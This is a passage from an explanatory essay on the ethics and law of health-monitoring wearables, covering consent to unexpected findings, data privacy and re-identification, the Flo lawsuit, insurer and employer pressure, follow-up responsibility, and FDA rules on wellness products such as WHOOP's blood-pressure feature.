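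Two cases the commission describes show why people might disagree about whether to be told of unexpected findings. In one, a researcher noticed a mass in the brain scan of a medical student who had volunteered for a study, and the student credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. In the other, a woman collapsed during a marathon after drinking too much water, and doctors found a small brain tumour that might never affect her. She had been monitoring it anxiously for almost ten years. Both women would have had to decide beforehand whether they wanted to know, without knowing which outcome to expect.

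Supporters of the right not to know argue that information can do harm without being useful, and that only the person concerned can judge whether it is worth having. Opponents reply that people need information to run their own lives, so choosing ignorance weakens the autonomy that the right is meant to protect. This objection is strong when knowledge would lead to effective treatment, but weak for someone like Graham, whose AF would normally go untreated.

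Professional bodies have disagreed too. The commission advised clinicians to respect a patient's wish not to know as far as their duty to the patient allows. It said researchers could let participants opt out of receiving findings or decline to enrol anyone who would refuse lifesaving ones. In the same year, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics told laboratories to look for certain genetic findings and report them whatever the patient preferred, though it changed its position in 2014 to let patients opt out.

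A doctor who asks "Do you want to hear about something we found?" has already revealed that there is something to hear, so the patient can't refuse that knowledge. The same problem would arise if a watch company asked only the wearers its software had flagged whether they wanted to know about their blood pressure. For a wearer under 30, being asked would raise the estimated chance of hypertension from 14% to 47%, exactly as much as the alert itself would. If the company asked everyone before analysing any data, the question would reveal nothing about any particular wearer.

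People would still have to learn that silent AF exists and can cause a stroke. This may worry some of them, but general knowledge is much easier to live with than a personal result.

A watch has an advantage over a hospital in respecting a user's refusal of a result. A radiologist can't avoid knowing about a mass once they have seen it, but a watch company can never run the detector, so no result exists. This works only if the company also doesn't run the detector on stored recordings for its own purposes, such as improving the software, because it would then hold a result that the wearer had declined.

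### A better consent screen

A company could put most of this into practice by asking about each condition separately, instead of offering a single button for "heart health". Users could then choose to hear about high blood pressure, which is common and treatable, but not about brief AF.

Each choice should come with error rates for the user's age group. For hypertension, the screen for a 25-year-old might read: "Of 1,000 people your age, about 124 will get an alert in the first month. Of these, 58 will have high blood pressure and 66 won't. Another 82 will have it and get no alert." The commission advises doctors to give absolute risks like these, which are easier to understand than relative ones.

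The figures should also cover the time people will actually wear the watch. At the 13.6% rate in Apple's six-month study, the number of people with a false alert would rise from 66 in the first month to about 117. The higher figure is less certain, but it is closer to what a buyer needs to know.

Graham's choice about AF would probably depend less on any error rate than on being told, "If you are under 65 and have no other risk factors, doctors would not normally treat brief AF." Knowing this, he could reasonably decide not to look for it.

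The next part is a follow-up plan agreed before any alert. For a rhythm alert, this could be the Michigan procedure of repeated watch ECGs with a stopping point. The screen could also include a question about which doctor he would contact and a warning that further tests may cost money and reveal other things. People can think about this more calmly during set-up than on the evening of an alert.

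The last part is renewal, in which the company could ask for consent again once a year and whenever it adds a condition, changes the error rates substantially, or the user moves into an age group with different figures. The company must also decide what happens if the user doesn't answer. Renewal is a formality if the feature keeps running anyway, but if it stops, the absence of alerts may falsely reassure a wearer who relies on it. It seems best to pause features whose benefit is unproven, with a clear notice that they are off, and to keep emergency features running.

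### Dynamic consent and consent fatigue

This design is a form of *dynamic consent*, in which people give and revise consent over time through an interface. Eversdijk and colleagues describe versions that let users pause recording, delete data afterwards, or switch data sharing on and off in an app.

The main objection is that people who get too many requests stop reading them and accept everything, a problem known as consent fatigue. Apple's hypertension feature takes a recording about every two hours, so asking permission each time would mean roughly 4,400 requests a year. By contrast, a yearly review of eight features at two minutes each would take 16 minutes, about half the time needed to read the privacy policy in the estimate that Sui and colleagues cite.

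Giving users more control also makes a device harder to use. Eversdijk and colleagues warn that adjustable privacy settings may exclude people with poor digital skills, and suggest that some would be better off with preset protections and no app at all. A company should therefore ask only about changes that could alter someone's decision, and choose cautious defaults for people who never open the settings.

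Experts generally favour dynamic consent. Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, ran a Delphi study, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds and can reconsider its answers. In the final round, 27 experts rated 63 recommendations for using patients' reports and data from devices in healthcare AI. At least 80% of the panel agreed with 55 of them. The results on consent were:

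| Recommendation | Experts who agreed | Reached 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Make consent understandable at different levels of health literacy | 25 of 27 | Yes |
| Use dynamic, continuously updated consent | 24 of 27 | Yes |
| Let people view, manage and withdraw consent at any time | 23 of 27 | Yes |
| Let people authorise specific uses separately | 22 of 27 | Yes |
| Periodically review and reaffirm consent mechanisms | 20 of 27 | No |

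The panel didn't clearly reject renewal, since periodic review fell two votes short of passing and separate consent would have failed if one more expert had disagreed. Seringa and colleagues suggest that some members saw periodic review as a burden on institutions or redundant under existing law, and preferred to build flexibility into the system from the start.

These results are expert opinion and don't show that dynamic consent improves understanding or avoids fatigue, because nobody tested it on users. The panel also rated each proposal separately, so its members could support all of them without choosing between them when they conflict. Of the 27 members, 21 were from Portugal, 8 worked for technology companies and only 2 represented patients. No formally trained ethicist or legal scholar took part, although the researchers had invited some.

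### Does monitoring make people more autonomous?

Companies often say that wearables let people take control of their health. Owens and Cribb (2017), in *'My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!'*, tested that claim against two ideas of autonomy. *Procedural* autonomy is the ability to think a decision through and act on desires one endorses on reflection. *Substantive-relational* autonomy also requires a real opportunity to carry the decision out, which depends on money, time and other people.

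They argue that wearables do more for the first than for the second. Readings can help someone decide to exercise, but they don't provide free evenings or money for a gym. People who can't act on the advice may become anxious and blame themselves. The same applies to alerts. Graham had a GP and a cardiologist, whereas an American without health insurance might learn that he could have AF and be unable to afford the tests. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues likewise held that handling unexpected findings ethically requires a health system that is open to everyone and can deal with them.

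Owens and Cribb also doubt that wearables always support good thinking. Users may not notice that a company is steering them when their watch comes with goals its maker chose, prompts them to stand up, and gives them awards for obeying. Sui and colleagues add that Garmin watches suggest articles to runners who miss their goals, and that these articles also promote Garmin's products.

Owens and Cribb take their title from the essayist David Sedaris, who began by walking an extra 3,000 steps to please his Fitbit and eventually reached 60,000 a day, more than 25 miles. When the device stopped working he felt free, but five hours later he ordered another by express delivery. It is hard to tell whether the Fitbit helped him do what he really wanted or gave him a different goal. We can't learn from a comic essay how often this happens, but it is evidently possible to follow a device willingly and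 still wonder whether you are in control.

Defenders can reply that people who hire a personal trainer want to be pushed, and nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy. Owens and Cribb accept that prompts can help people reach goals they have set for themselves. They also cite trial evidence that activity monitors may offer no advantage over standard weight-loss programmes. If the devices change behaviour that little, companies are overstating how much they empower people, and critics may be exaggerating the risk of manipulation.

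The argument that alerts support autonomy is strongest when the wearer chose that particular alert and can do something useful in response. This argument could weaken if monitoring becomes normal. Predel and Steger warn that people may one day regard refusing smartwatch screening as irrational, so that anyone who declined it would have to justify themselves.

### People with dementia

A person typically has the capacity to consent if they can understand information about a proposed treatment and appreciate what it means for their body and future, according to *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* (Schmitz-Luhn and Chandler, 2022). Someone with early dementia may meet that standard when they first put on a watch but not two years later. Someone else must then decide for them. Depending on the country, this may be a court-appointed guardian, a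 person the patient chose in advance, or a relative or official specified by law.

A relative may want the monitoring more than the wearer does. Older adults view remote monitoring less favourably than their adult children do because they weigh the risks and benefits differently, according to Largent, Karlawish and Wexler (2024) in *From an idea to the marketplace*. A son who worries about his mother falling may accept less privacy for her in exchange for his own peace of mind. But he shouldn't assume that she would refuse, because *Privacy Barriers in Health Monitoring* suggests that people who are losing cognitive abilities might prefer to disclose more in exchange for better medical help.

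It is best to ask people early, while they can still answer, and to include the question of what should happen after an alert. A woman who accepts a watch in case she gets lost may not want hospital tests for an abnormal heart rhythm that causes no symptoms. If her family turns on every feature, they may later have to decide whether she should take an anticoagulant, a decision she would never have wanted to consider.

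Withdrawing consent is harder, because people may forget that a sensor is collecting data, and suddenly stopping it could be dangerous if carers depend on it. Schmitz-Luhn and Chandler recommend an obvious way to turn off or remove the device that the system can distinguish from an accident. But sensor data can't show why someone with dementia keeps taking off a watch. The strap may itch, or taking it off may be the only way they can still refuse. Carers should probably treat repeated removal as an objection unless they find another reason. Largent and colleagues also want users to be able to revoke other people's access easily, since family relationships change.

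### Children

Parents normally consent for young children, while older children can take part in the decision. Consumer devices can bypass both steps. For *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* (2023), Zahedivash, Chubb and colleagues searched the records of a Stanford children's hospital for patients whose notes mentioned an Apple Watch. Apple limits the ECG to people aged 22 or over, but the young patients who recorded one had changed their age in the settings or used an adult relative's watch.

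The age limit exists because Apple designed its heart-rate alerts for adults, and its ECG software has no category for the fast rhythms most common in children with rhythm disorders. A child who claims to be 22 also gets information written for adults, and any error rates in it would be wrong for a child.

Some children clearly benefited anyway. Of 41 with a confirmed rhythm disorder, 29 received a new diagnosis after the watch's findings led doctors to investigate. But of 73 who used the watch for heart monitoring and had no disorder found, 18 had seen a heart specialist mainly because of its notifications. The study covers only children who reached one specialist hospital, so it can't show how often watches help or alarm children in general.

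Stricter age checks would prevent some false alarms but might also have delayed some of those 29 diagnoses. A version tested on children would be better, with consent from a parent and agreement from any child old enough to understand it. The company should ask for consent again when the child becomes an adult, and offer to delete the earlier recordings.

### Devices that call for help

Cardiac-arrest detectors raise the opposite problem, because wearers are unconscious when they need the device and can't consent. About 40% of cardiac arrests outside hospital happen with nobody watching, so a device that summons help could save lives. Google has sold a watch with this feature since 2024, and several members of Eversdijk's team work on a Dutch device called BECA.

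BECA monitors the wearer's pulse and movement. If both suggest a cardiac arrest, it sounds an alarm and vibrates so that the wearer can cancel a false alarm. If the wearer doesn't respond, it sends their location to the emergency services, which alert an ambulance and trained volunteers nearby. The device therefore treats silence as agreement to share the wearer's location and call for help. That is reasonable for someone who has agreed to this in advance, since waiting for a clearer answer could be fatal. But a heavy sleeper may also fail to respond to a false alarm, and could wake to find an ambulance crew or volunteers at the door.

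Wearers need to know this and make some decisions before they turn the device on. They may have to share their home address, which also affects anyone who lives with them. Sleep and activity data can also reveal the habits of a partner who may not have agreed to anything. A person who has formally refused resuscitation should probably not use the device, because the volunteers may not know about the refusal.

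Agreeing to be rescued from a cardiac arrest is also different from agreeing to be screened for atrial fibrillation (AF). The same sensors could detect both, but Eversdijk and colleagues advise developers to postpone AF screening until false alarms are rarer, and perhaps to leave it out. They want the device to collect only the data it needs to detect a cardiac arrest, so that people who want help in an emergency don't have to accept years of heart-rhythm alerts.

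## Who sees the data and what they can infer

The watch company has five months of Graham's pulse data, and other organisations may have copies of some of it. Different people may see each copy, and different laws may apply to it.

### One heart-rate record and its copies

Suppose Graham's watch records a heart rate of 71 beats a minute at ten past three one morning. The watch stores the reading and passes it to his phone, which may back it up to the watch company's server. If he asks an AI coach why he slept badly, software fetches the reading and may send it to another firm that runs the language model. An app he has connected may pass it to an advertising company. If he shows it to a doctor, it may end up in his medical record.

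| Where the reading is | Who can read it | Main privacy rules in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and phone | Graham, anyone who can unlock the phone, and apps he has given access | Few, apart from limits on police searches |
| Company's server | The company, unless only Graham holds the encryption key, and courts that order it to hand over data | The company's own promises, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce, and some state laws |
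| AI service | The firm that runs the model, possibly including staff who review conversations | The same |
| Advertising or analytics firm | That firm, and possibly its customers | The same, plus wiretapping laws in some states |
| Medical record | Clinic staff, insurers and others whom the law permits | The federal health privacy law, HIPAA |

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle data for them. Because protection depends on who holds the data, a heart rate reading is protected in a hospital's file but usually not on the watch company's server. In a September 2026 article listed among Techdirt's *Hipaa stories*, Jennifer Oliva says the law is narrower than its reputation suggests, and that even the records it covers can go to more recipients than patients might expect.

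HIPAA protection can also end when a patient moves a record. If someone tells a hospital to send their file to an independent app, HIPAA no longer applies to the app's copy, according to the US health department's *FAQs* (HHS, 2019). But the hospital may be liable if data leaks from an app it provides, such as one it uses to treat patients (HHS, 2019). Two people with identical watches can therefore have different legal protection if only one of them got the watch from a clinic.

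New federal rules will probably lead to more health records being shared with apps. On 19 November 2026, the health department published changes to HIPAA that strengthen patients' right to their records and make the records easier to share for coordinated care (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). Hospitals will have 15 days to respond to a request and must send records to personal health apps free of charge, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). The official in charge said she was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing and care (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). It may well do so, but people who send their records to a chatbot, as the Washington Post columnist did, may not realise that HIPAA doesn't protect the copies they send.

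Another federal rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of a breach, but it doesn't limit what data they collect. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) explains that a breach includes any disclosure the user didn't authorise, not only a hack. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, when the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

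Congress could close the gap. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* that a Senate committee advanced a bill in August 2026 to create HIPAA-like rules for data from wearables and health apps. The committee removed a requirement to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by Sahha, a company that sells software to health apps. Removing it seems a mistake, since the notice would cost little and many users probably assume HIPAA does protect their data. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027.

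### European law and Washington's law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles data about people in the EU, and Britain has kept a similar law. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover companies that HIPAA leaves out.

| | HIPAA | GDPR | Washington's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the watch company's copy? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
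| Does it cover guesses about health? | Only if an organisation bound by HIPAA holds them | Yes, if they concern an identifiable person | Yes, even if the company drew them from non-health data |
| When can the holder share health data? | For treatment, payment and running healthcare, without asking the patient | With explicit consent or on another specified legal ground | With separate consent, or when the service the person asked for needs it |
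| Can individuals sue under it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The GDPR also requires companies to tell people how and why they process data. *Privacy, ethics, transparency, and accountability in AI systems for wearable devices* (Radanliev, 2025) contrasts this legal duty with the more business-friendly American approach. But the GDPR and Washington's act both rely heavily on consent, which is weak when people accept a long policy in under a minute. Unlike the GDPR, Washington's act requires a company to get a signed authorisation, which expires after a year, before it sells health data, so few people would agree to a sale by accident.

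### What a pulse can reveal

People who see a heart-rate record can infer things its owner never entered. During pregnancy, resting pulse rises and body temperature stays up after ovulation instead of falling back, so data from a ring that measures both could suggest a pregnancy before the wearer has told anyone. The same signals can indicate an infection. Sleep and movement often change with depression, though the link is much too weak to diagnose anyone.

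Drinking also affects the pulse. In a 2018 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Pietilä, Helander and colleagues used data from 4,098 Finnish employees who had worn heart monitors in workplace health programmes, and compared each person's nights after drinking with their nights without alcohol. A measure of the body's recovery in the first hours of sleep, which software calculated from the heartbeat, was 9 percentage points lower after light drinking, 24 after moderate and 39 after heavy.

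These are averages, and a guess about one night could easily be wrong. Suppose software catches 80% of heavy-drinking nights and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If someone drinks heavily on 5% of nights, only about 30% of the flagged nights will be correct. The rest might be due to a fever, a late meal or a sick child. An insurer could still act on the guess, and the customer would have no chance to correct it. Zhu and colleagues found that language models often draw conclusions the data don't support, which makes such errors more likely.

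People can't easily object to inferences they don't know about. In *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research*, Muller, van Delden and colleagues (2025) argue that AI makes it harder for people to find out who uses their data and why.

### Why removing names may not be enough

Companies often say that they share only data without names. But a few known facts can be enough to pick out one person. If a dataset has *N* people, and each known fact is true of a share *p* of them, the expected number who match every fact by chance is:

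N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

In a dataset of one million watch owners, a colleague of Graham's could probably identify his record from four facts. The colleague knows that Graham is male (half of the owners), is 47 (1 in 50) and lives in a particular town (1 in 500). On average, 20 people would match all three. Graham also ran a local race one Sunday morning, which is true of perhaps 1 in 100 of them. That leaves an expected 0.2 people who match by chance, so a record that fits is probably Graham's, and the colleague can read his AF alert. This calculation assumes that the facts are independent, and real ones often overlap, but a watch also records many more facts that could help identify him.

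In a 2018 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Na, Yang and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could identify people from their movement data. The data came from an American health survey whose participants wore motion sensors for several days, and the researchers reduced it to totals for each 20 minutes. The algorithm learned from some of the days, then tried to match the remaining days to the right person with the help of demographic facts such as age and sex. In one round of the survey, it succeeded for 4,478 of 4,720 adults (94.9%) and 2,120 of 2,427 children (87.4%).

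Identifying people would be harder for a real attacker, who would need a second set of movement data with names attached, such as one held by an employer or another app. Many of the people in it might be missing from the first set. The algorithm also relied partly on demographic facts. But it had only a few days of movement data, while companies may have years of movement, pulse and location data.

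### The Flo case

Users of the period-tracking app Flo typed in most of their data themselves, but the case against Flo is still relevant to wearables because the trial evidence showed how data can get from an app to an advertising company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes this evidence in detail.

Flo's app included a software development kit from Facebook, now Meta, which is ready-made code that can measure how people use an app and improve its advertising. New users had to answer a short survey, which began by asking whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle. When a user tapped "Next", Flo's code turned the answer into a label such as "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT" and called Facebook's code, which sent the label to Meta.

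Meta also received the user's age and Flo's calculation of where she was in her cycle or whether she was pregnant. It learned whether she knew the date of her last period, but not the date itself. Facebook's code added device and advertising identifiers, which Meta could use to match the answers to a Facebook profile. The code collected these identifiers even from users who had no profile.

In August 2025 a jury unanimously found that Meta had broken California's Invasion of Privacy Act by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications with the Flo app without their consent. The following month, the judge rejected Meta's attempts to overturn the verdict. Meta denied wrongdoing and said its terms forbid developers from sending it health information. This defence has some merit, since Flo chose what to log and wrote the labels, but a ban in the terms does little to protect users if the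 code transmits the data anyway.

The users had less success with their claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality law. The judge saw "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence did not fit that law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled. It denied all the claims and stressed that the settlement included no admission of wrongdoing, according to Digital Health's *Meta found liable for using period-tracking data from Flo Health* (2025).

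Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to settle a privacy lawsuit covering roughly 12 million users of Flo's menstrual app (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod*, 2026). A third company, Flurry, brought the total to $59.5 million, according to the users' lawyers (Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*). In October 2026 the judge said he would give final approval, but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5% (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*). The settlement comes to about $5 per user before fees, though users who filed a claim may get more because only they will be paid.

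Meta could owe billions of dollars for violating the privacy of people who used the Flo period tracker, though probably not the $190 billion that Digital Health mentioned. That figure assumes 38 million women, but the verdict covers only users in California. Their lawyer estimated up to 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). California's law allows $5,000 per violation (Wellbank, *Jury Finds Meta Violated Flo Period Tracker Users' Privacy in Lawsuit Verdict*, 2025), so one violation each would come to up to $8 billion. The judge had not settled the damages by the end of September 2025.

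Hospitals may have leaked data in a similar way. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a federal judge has allowed four groups of Facebook users to sue Meta together over tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. The court has not yet decided whether their allegations are true.

### Employers, insurers and armed forces

An advertiser who sees Graham's data can annoy him, but an employer or insurer can refuse him a job or insurance. That power also makes it harder to tell whether he freely agreed to share his data with them.

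In 2018 West Virginia's insurer for public employees planned to charge members an extra $25 a month if they didn't take part in a wellness programme that used an app and fitness tracking. Teachers objected, and the state dropped the plan. By then, American regulators had allowed employers to offer wellness programmes with rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of an individual's health insurance, which could come to around $2,000 a year. A cleaner may not be able to ignore a sum that a manager probably can. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the regulators had not justified calling such programmes voluntary.

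In 2017, European data protection authorities advised that employees can rarely consent freely to an employer's use of health data from wearables, because they depend on that employer. Washington's act protects workers less, because it doesn't cover people acting in an employment context.

Insurers can pressure customers to share data without imposing a penalty for refusing. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described in 2011 how voluntary disclosure can "unravel". Suppose five customers cost an insurer $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 a year, and all pay the average of $300. The insurer then offers to charge people what their watch data suggest they will cost. The two cheapest customers accept. The other three cost $400 on average, so their premium rises to $400 and the $300 customer accepts too. The average for the last two is $450, so the $400 customer also accepts. Only the most expensive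 customer is left, and everyone can infer why. Sharing was voluntary throughout, but the premium for not sharing rose from $300 to $500.

Real markets don't unravel so neatly, because many healthy people have no watch or dislike sharing their data, and the readings predict costs poorly. The law can also stop the process. American health insurers generally can't charge people more for being ill, but life insurers can. Since 2018, the life insurer John Hancock has included with all its life policies a programme that rewards exercise recorded by wearables. A defender would say that it rewards healthy habits, which is reasonable as long as the rewards depend on things people can choose, such as how much Graham runs, rather than on whether he has AF.

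Soldiers have the least freedom to refuse, because a commander can order them to wear a device. The data can also endanger them. In January 2018 people noticed that the fitness company Strava's public map of exercise routes revealed the outlines of military bases, even though it showed no names. That August the Pentagon banned location tracking on devices in operational areas. A health finding can also end a career, since a pilot with atrial fibrillation may lose permission to fly. Pilots who fear this have a reason not to wear a monitor.

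Agreement seems voluntary only if people can refuse without losing anything they need and the organisation can't see who refused. Some monitoring may be justified without consent, such as checking whether a lorry driver is too tired to drive. The employer should then defend it openly as a safety rule and measure only alertness at work. Calling it a wellness programme would hide that drivers have no choice.

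### When privacy gets in the way of follow-up

Keeping data private also has drawbacks. Someone has to see Graham's ECG to confirm his alert. The nurses in EQUAL could do this only because patients sent in their recordings. Researchers need to know wearers' skin tone and later test results to find out whether alerts work equally well on dark skin. Without this information, a company can't discover that its alerts are failing one group.

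Most people are happy to share with a doctor, but few do. In the Yale analysis, the share of adults willing to do so fell from 81.3% in 2020 to 73.4% in 2024, while the share who had done so in the past year rose from 14.2% to 19.2%, as McNeal reported. Other surveys found similar gaps:

| Group | Willing to share | Had shared |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2022 (Yale analysis) | 78.7% | 19.0% |
| US wearable users, 2022 | 78.4% | 26.5% |
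| US cancer survivors who use wearables | 77.5% | 35.4% |

The second row comes from *Usage Trends and Data Sharing Practices of Healthcare Wearable Devices*, and its higher figure for actual sharing may reflect differences in who was counted. The last row comes from *Wearable Device Adoption, Physical Activity, and Health Data Sharing*, in which only 98 people answered the question about actual sharing. People who see doctors more often also have more chances to share their data.

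Privacy fears can't explain most of the gap, because these people say they are willing to share their data. Doctors are a more likely cause. The American Medical Association's *International physician survey on consumer wearables* (2026) found that at most 6% of physicians in each of six countries use wearable data in their clinical workflow. The roughly 2,200 physicians surveyed were generally interested but had concerns about payment, liability and the evidence, according to O'Reilly's *Which specialties lead the way on using wearable data for care*. As a result, users' readings may reach an advertising firm more easily than their own doctor.

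### Sharing less data

Processing data on the device removes many of these risks. If the watch analyses the pulse and the company never receives the recording, the company can't sell it, lose it to hackers or hand it to a court. A controlling partner, or anyone else who knows the phone's passcode, can still see the data on it. Without the recordings, the company also can't check its own errors, as Apple has found with its hypertension alerts.

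It could learn about errors without collecting everyone's data, because an audit needs surprisingly few people. To estimate a positive predictive value of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, a company needs follow-up results from:

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323 alerted people

It would need that many people in each group it compares, plus a similar number without alerts to find missed cases. A few thousand paid volunteers would be enough for several groups. Volunteers may differ from other wearers, but they can give informed consent to this one use.

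A company could also ask all wearers while protecting each answer. Suppose the phone asks whether a doctor confirmed the alert, then secretly tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends a random yes or no. Nobody can be sure whether any one person's answer is real or random, but if 60% of the answers are yes, the company can estimate the true share as 2 × 60% − 50% = 70%. Because of the added noise, it needs about 1,475 people instead of 323 for the same precision, which is easy with millions of users.

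When several hospitals hold the data, researchers can use a related method called federated analysis, in which each hospital runs the calculation on its own records and sends out only the results. Muller and colleagues list it among the safeguards in Hypermarker, a European project on treating hypertension. The results can still reveal something about individuals if a group is very small.

For follow-up care, it is best to share only what the recipient needs. Graham's GP needs the alert and his watch ECGs, not five months of sleep and location data. The company could offer a button that sends just those recordings to one clinic, through a link that expires on a set date. The clinic will still keep a copy in his medical record, as it should, and an insurer may later ask about it. Limits on how the recipient uses the data also depend on someone checking that they are followed. Flo promised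 its users confidentiality too, and it took a lawsuit to establish where their answers had gone.

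## Who is responsible after an alert

The watch company spent almost nothing to send Graham's alert, and its part ended when it told him to talk to a doctor. Other people did all the follow-up work, which somebody had to pay for.

Many doctors now see patients because of wearables. In the American Medical Association's *AMA Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* (2026), the six-country survey mentioned earlier, 16% of doctors said that patients booked visits at least weekly because of wearable data. Barrington and colleagues found that 84% of the Welsh cardiologists they surveyed received a new referral linked to a wearable at least once a month. Often nobody pays for the extra work. The NHS has no payment pathway for it, and doctors surveyed for *Physician Attitudes on the Use of Smartwatch Cardiovascular Data in Patient Care* named missing billing codes and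 short appointments as major barriers.

### Makers, clinicians, health systems and users

The company has the clearest responsibility for the alert, because it wrote the software, set the threshold and makes money from the feature. It owes Graham more than a thermometer maker owes a customer who discovers a fever, because people take their temperature when they want to know it, usually when they feel ill, whereas the watch alerted Graham while he felt well. The comparison is still useful for limiting the company's duty. The company can publish error rates, screen out people the feature doesn't suit and explain how to confirm an alert, but it can't decide whether Graham needs an anticoagulant. If it had to pay for everything that followed an alert, it might drop useful features.

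A doctor whose patient brings up an alert should treat it like any other worrying result. Doctors can fairly object that they didn't order the test, and that responding may take an appointment from a sicker patient. These objections justify keeping the response brief, but not refusing to respond. They are much stronger grounds for rejecting a duty to read a continuous feed of data, since that work would never end.

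Only health services and insurers can set a common procedure and pay for it. Without one, each doctor decides alone, and the doctors in the Yale and UCSF survey chose 2.3 tests per case on average, so a procedure with a stopping point could easily cost less. Health services and insurers might object that this gives extra care to people who could afford a watch. Buyers do tend to be health-conscious already, according to *Consumer wearable devices and disease prevention* (POSTnote 741), an April 2025 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office. But these people will go to their doctors whether or not there is a procedure.

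Users have a modest duty too. It is reasonable to expect someone who turned on hypertension alerts to take a week of cuff readings before asking for an appointment. But many people don't follow up on alerts. In a Chinese study of more than 187,000 people with Huawei watches, only 262 of the 424 who received an irregular rhythm notification saw a health provider, according to *Wearable health monitoring*. Blaming the other 162 would be unfair if they had no way to judge how likely the notification was to be right, or couldn't afford the visit.

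### Medical devices and wellness products

Regulators mostly classify a wearable by its *intended use*, meaning what the maker sells it for, so two watches with the same sensor can fall under different rules. In the United States, a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a medical device, and the FDA reviews most new wearables of this kind before they go on sale. The FDA does not review *general wellness products*, which are low-risk products sold only for healthy living.

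The exemption for wellness products has two legal sources. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided the software is unrelated to disease. Other wellness products may still legally be devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against them (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*). The FDA can reverse that policy by issuing new guidance, but only Congress can change the definition.

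"Low risk" mainly means a low risk of direct physical harm. The product must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use a technology, such as a laser, that needs special controls to keep it from hurting people. A watch that shines a weak light on the wrist easily meets these conditions.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In 2025 WHOOP, an American fitness-band company, was selling a feature that estimated wearers' blood pressure daily. The company told wearers that the feature "is not a medical device", according to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*.

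The FDA disagreed, telling WHOOP in a warning letter of 14 July 2025 (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2025) that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" and that disclaimers could not change this. The agency pointed out that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. WHOOP had also advertised "medical-grade" insights and displayed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge.

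The FDA also rejected the idea that such estimates are low-risk. It said a falsely low estimate might reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor's cuff then gave a high reading, patient and doctor might both attribute it to nerves at the clinic, and the patient could go without treatment.

WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that August. On 6 January 2026 the FDA changed its position, issuing guidance that allowed blood pressure estimates to count as wellness outputs under certain conditions (Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026)). WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling, and on 17 June the FDA closed the case with a second letter (FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026)). The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against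 the modified version, but did not list the changes.

A falsely low estimate can still reassure someone with hypertension, however the product is labeled. The FDA's new conditions could plausibly make people less likely to rely on the estimate, but in 2025 the agency had evidence of users relying on the feature despite a disclaimer.

### Numbers with little advice

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets conditions for products that estimate blood pressure and similar measures. The products must be non-invasive, serve only wellness uses and not replace an authorised device. They must not "prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management" or show "values that mimic those used clinically unless validated".

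A wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is out of range. But the notification must not name a disease, describe the reading as "abnormal, pathological, or diagnostic", or include "clinical thresholds, diagnoses, or treatment recommendations". The product also cannot send ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

At a town hall on the guidance, FDA official Aneesh Deoras gave the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats a minute, the usual threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). A wellness product can use that threshold to trigger a notification but should not state the number or name the condition. Deoras suggested the wording "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by advice to check with a doctor if this is unexpected.

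The advice wearers get is therefore vague where they most need detail. Suppose a band estimates someone's blood pressure at 138/86. The app can show her trend and suggest that a doctor may be able to help, but it can't tell her that the estimate is above the 130/80 threshold for hypertension. She will probably look up the threshold, which is meant for cuff readings, and apply it to a wristband estimate. The most useful advice would be to take a week of cuff readings, but it isn't clear whether the FDA would count this as a specific clinical action.

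Validation is loosely defined too. Deoras said that the FDA has no specific requirements for it, that companies can do their own testing, and that publishing the results is encouraged but optional. Two products could both show "validated" blood pressure readings that differ greatly in accuracy.

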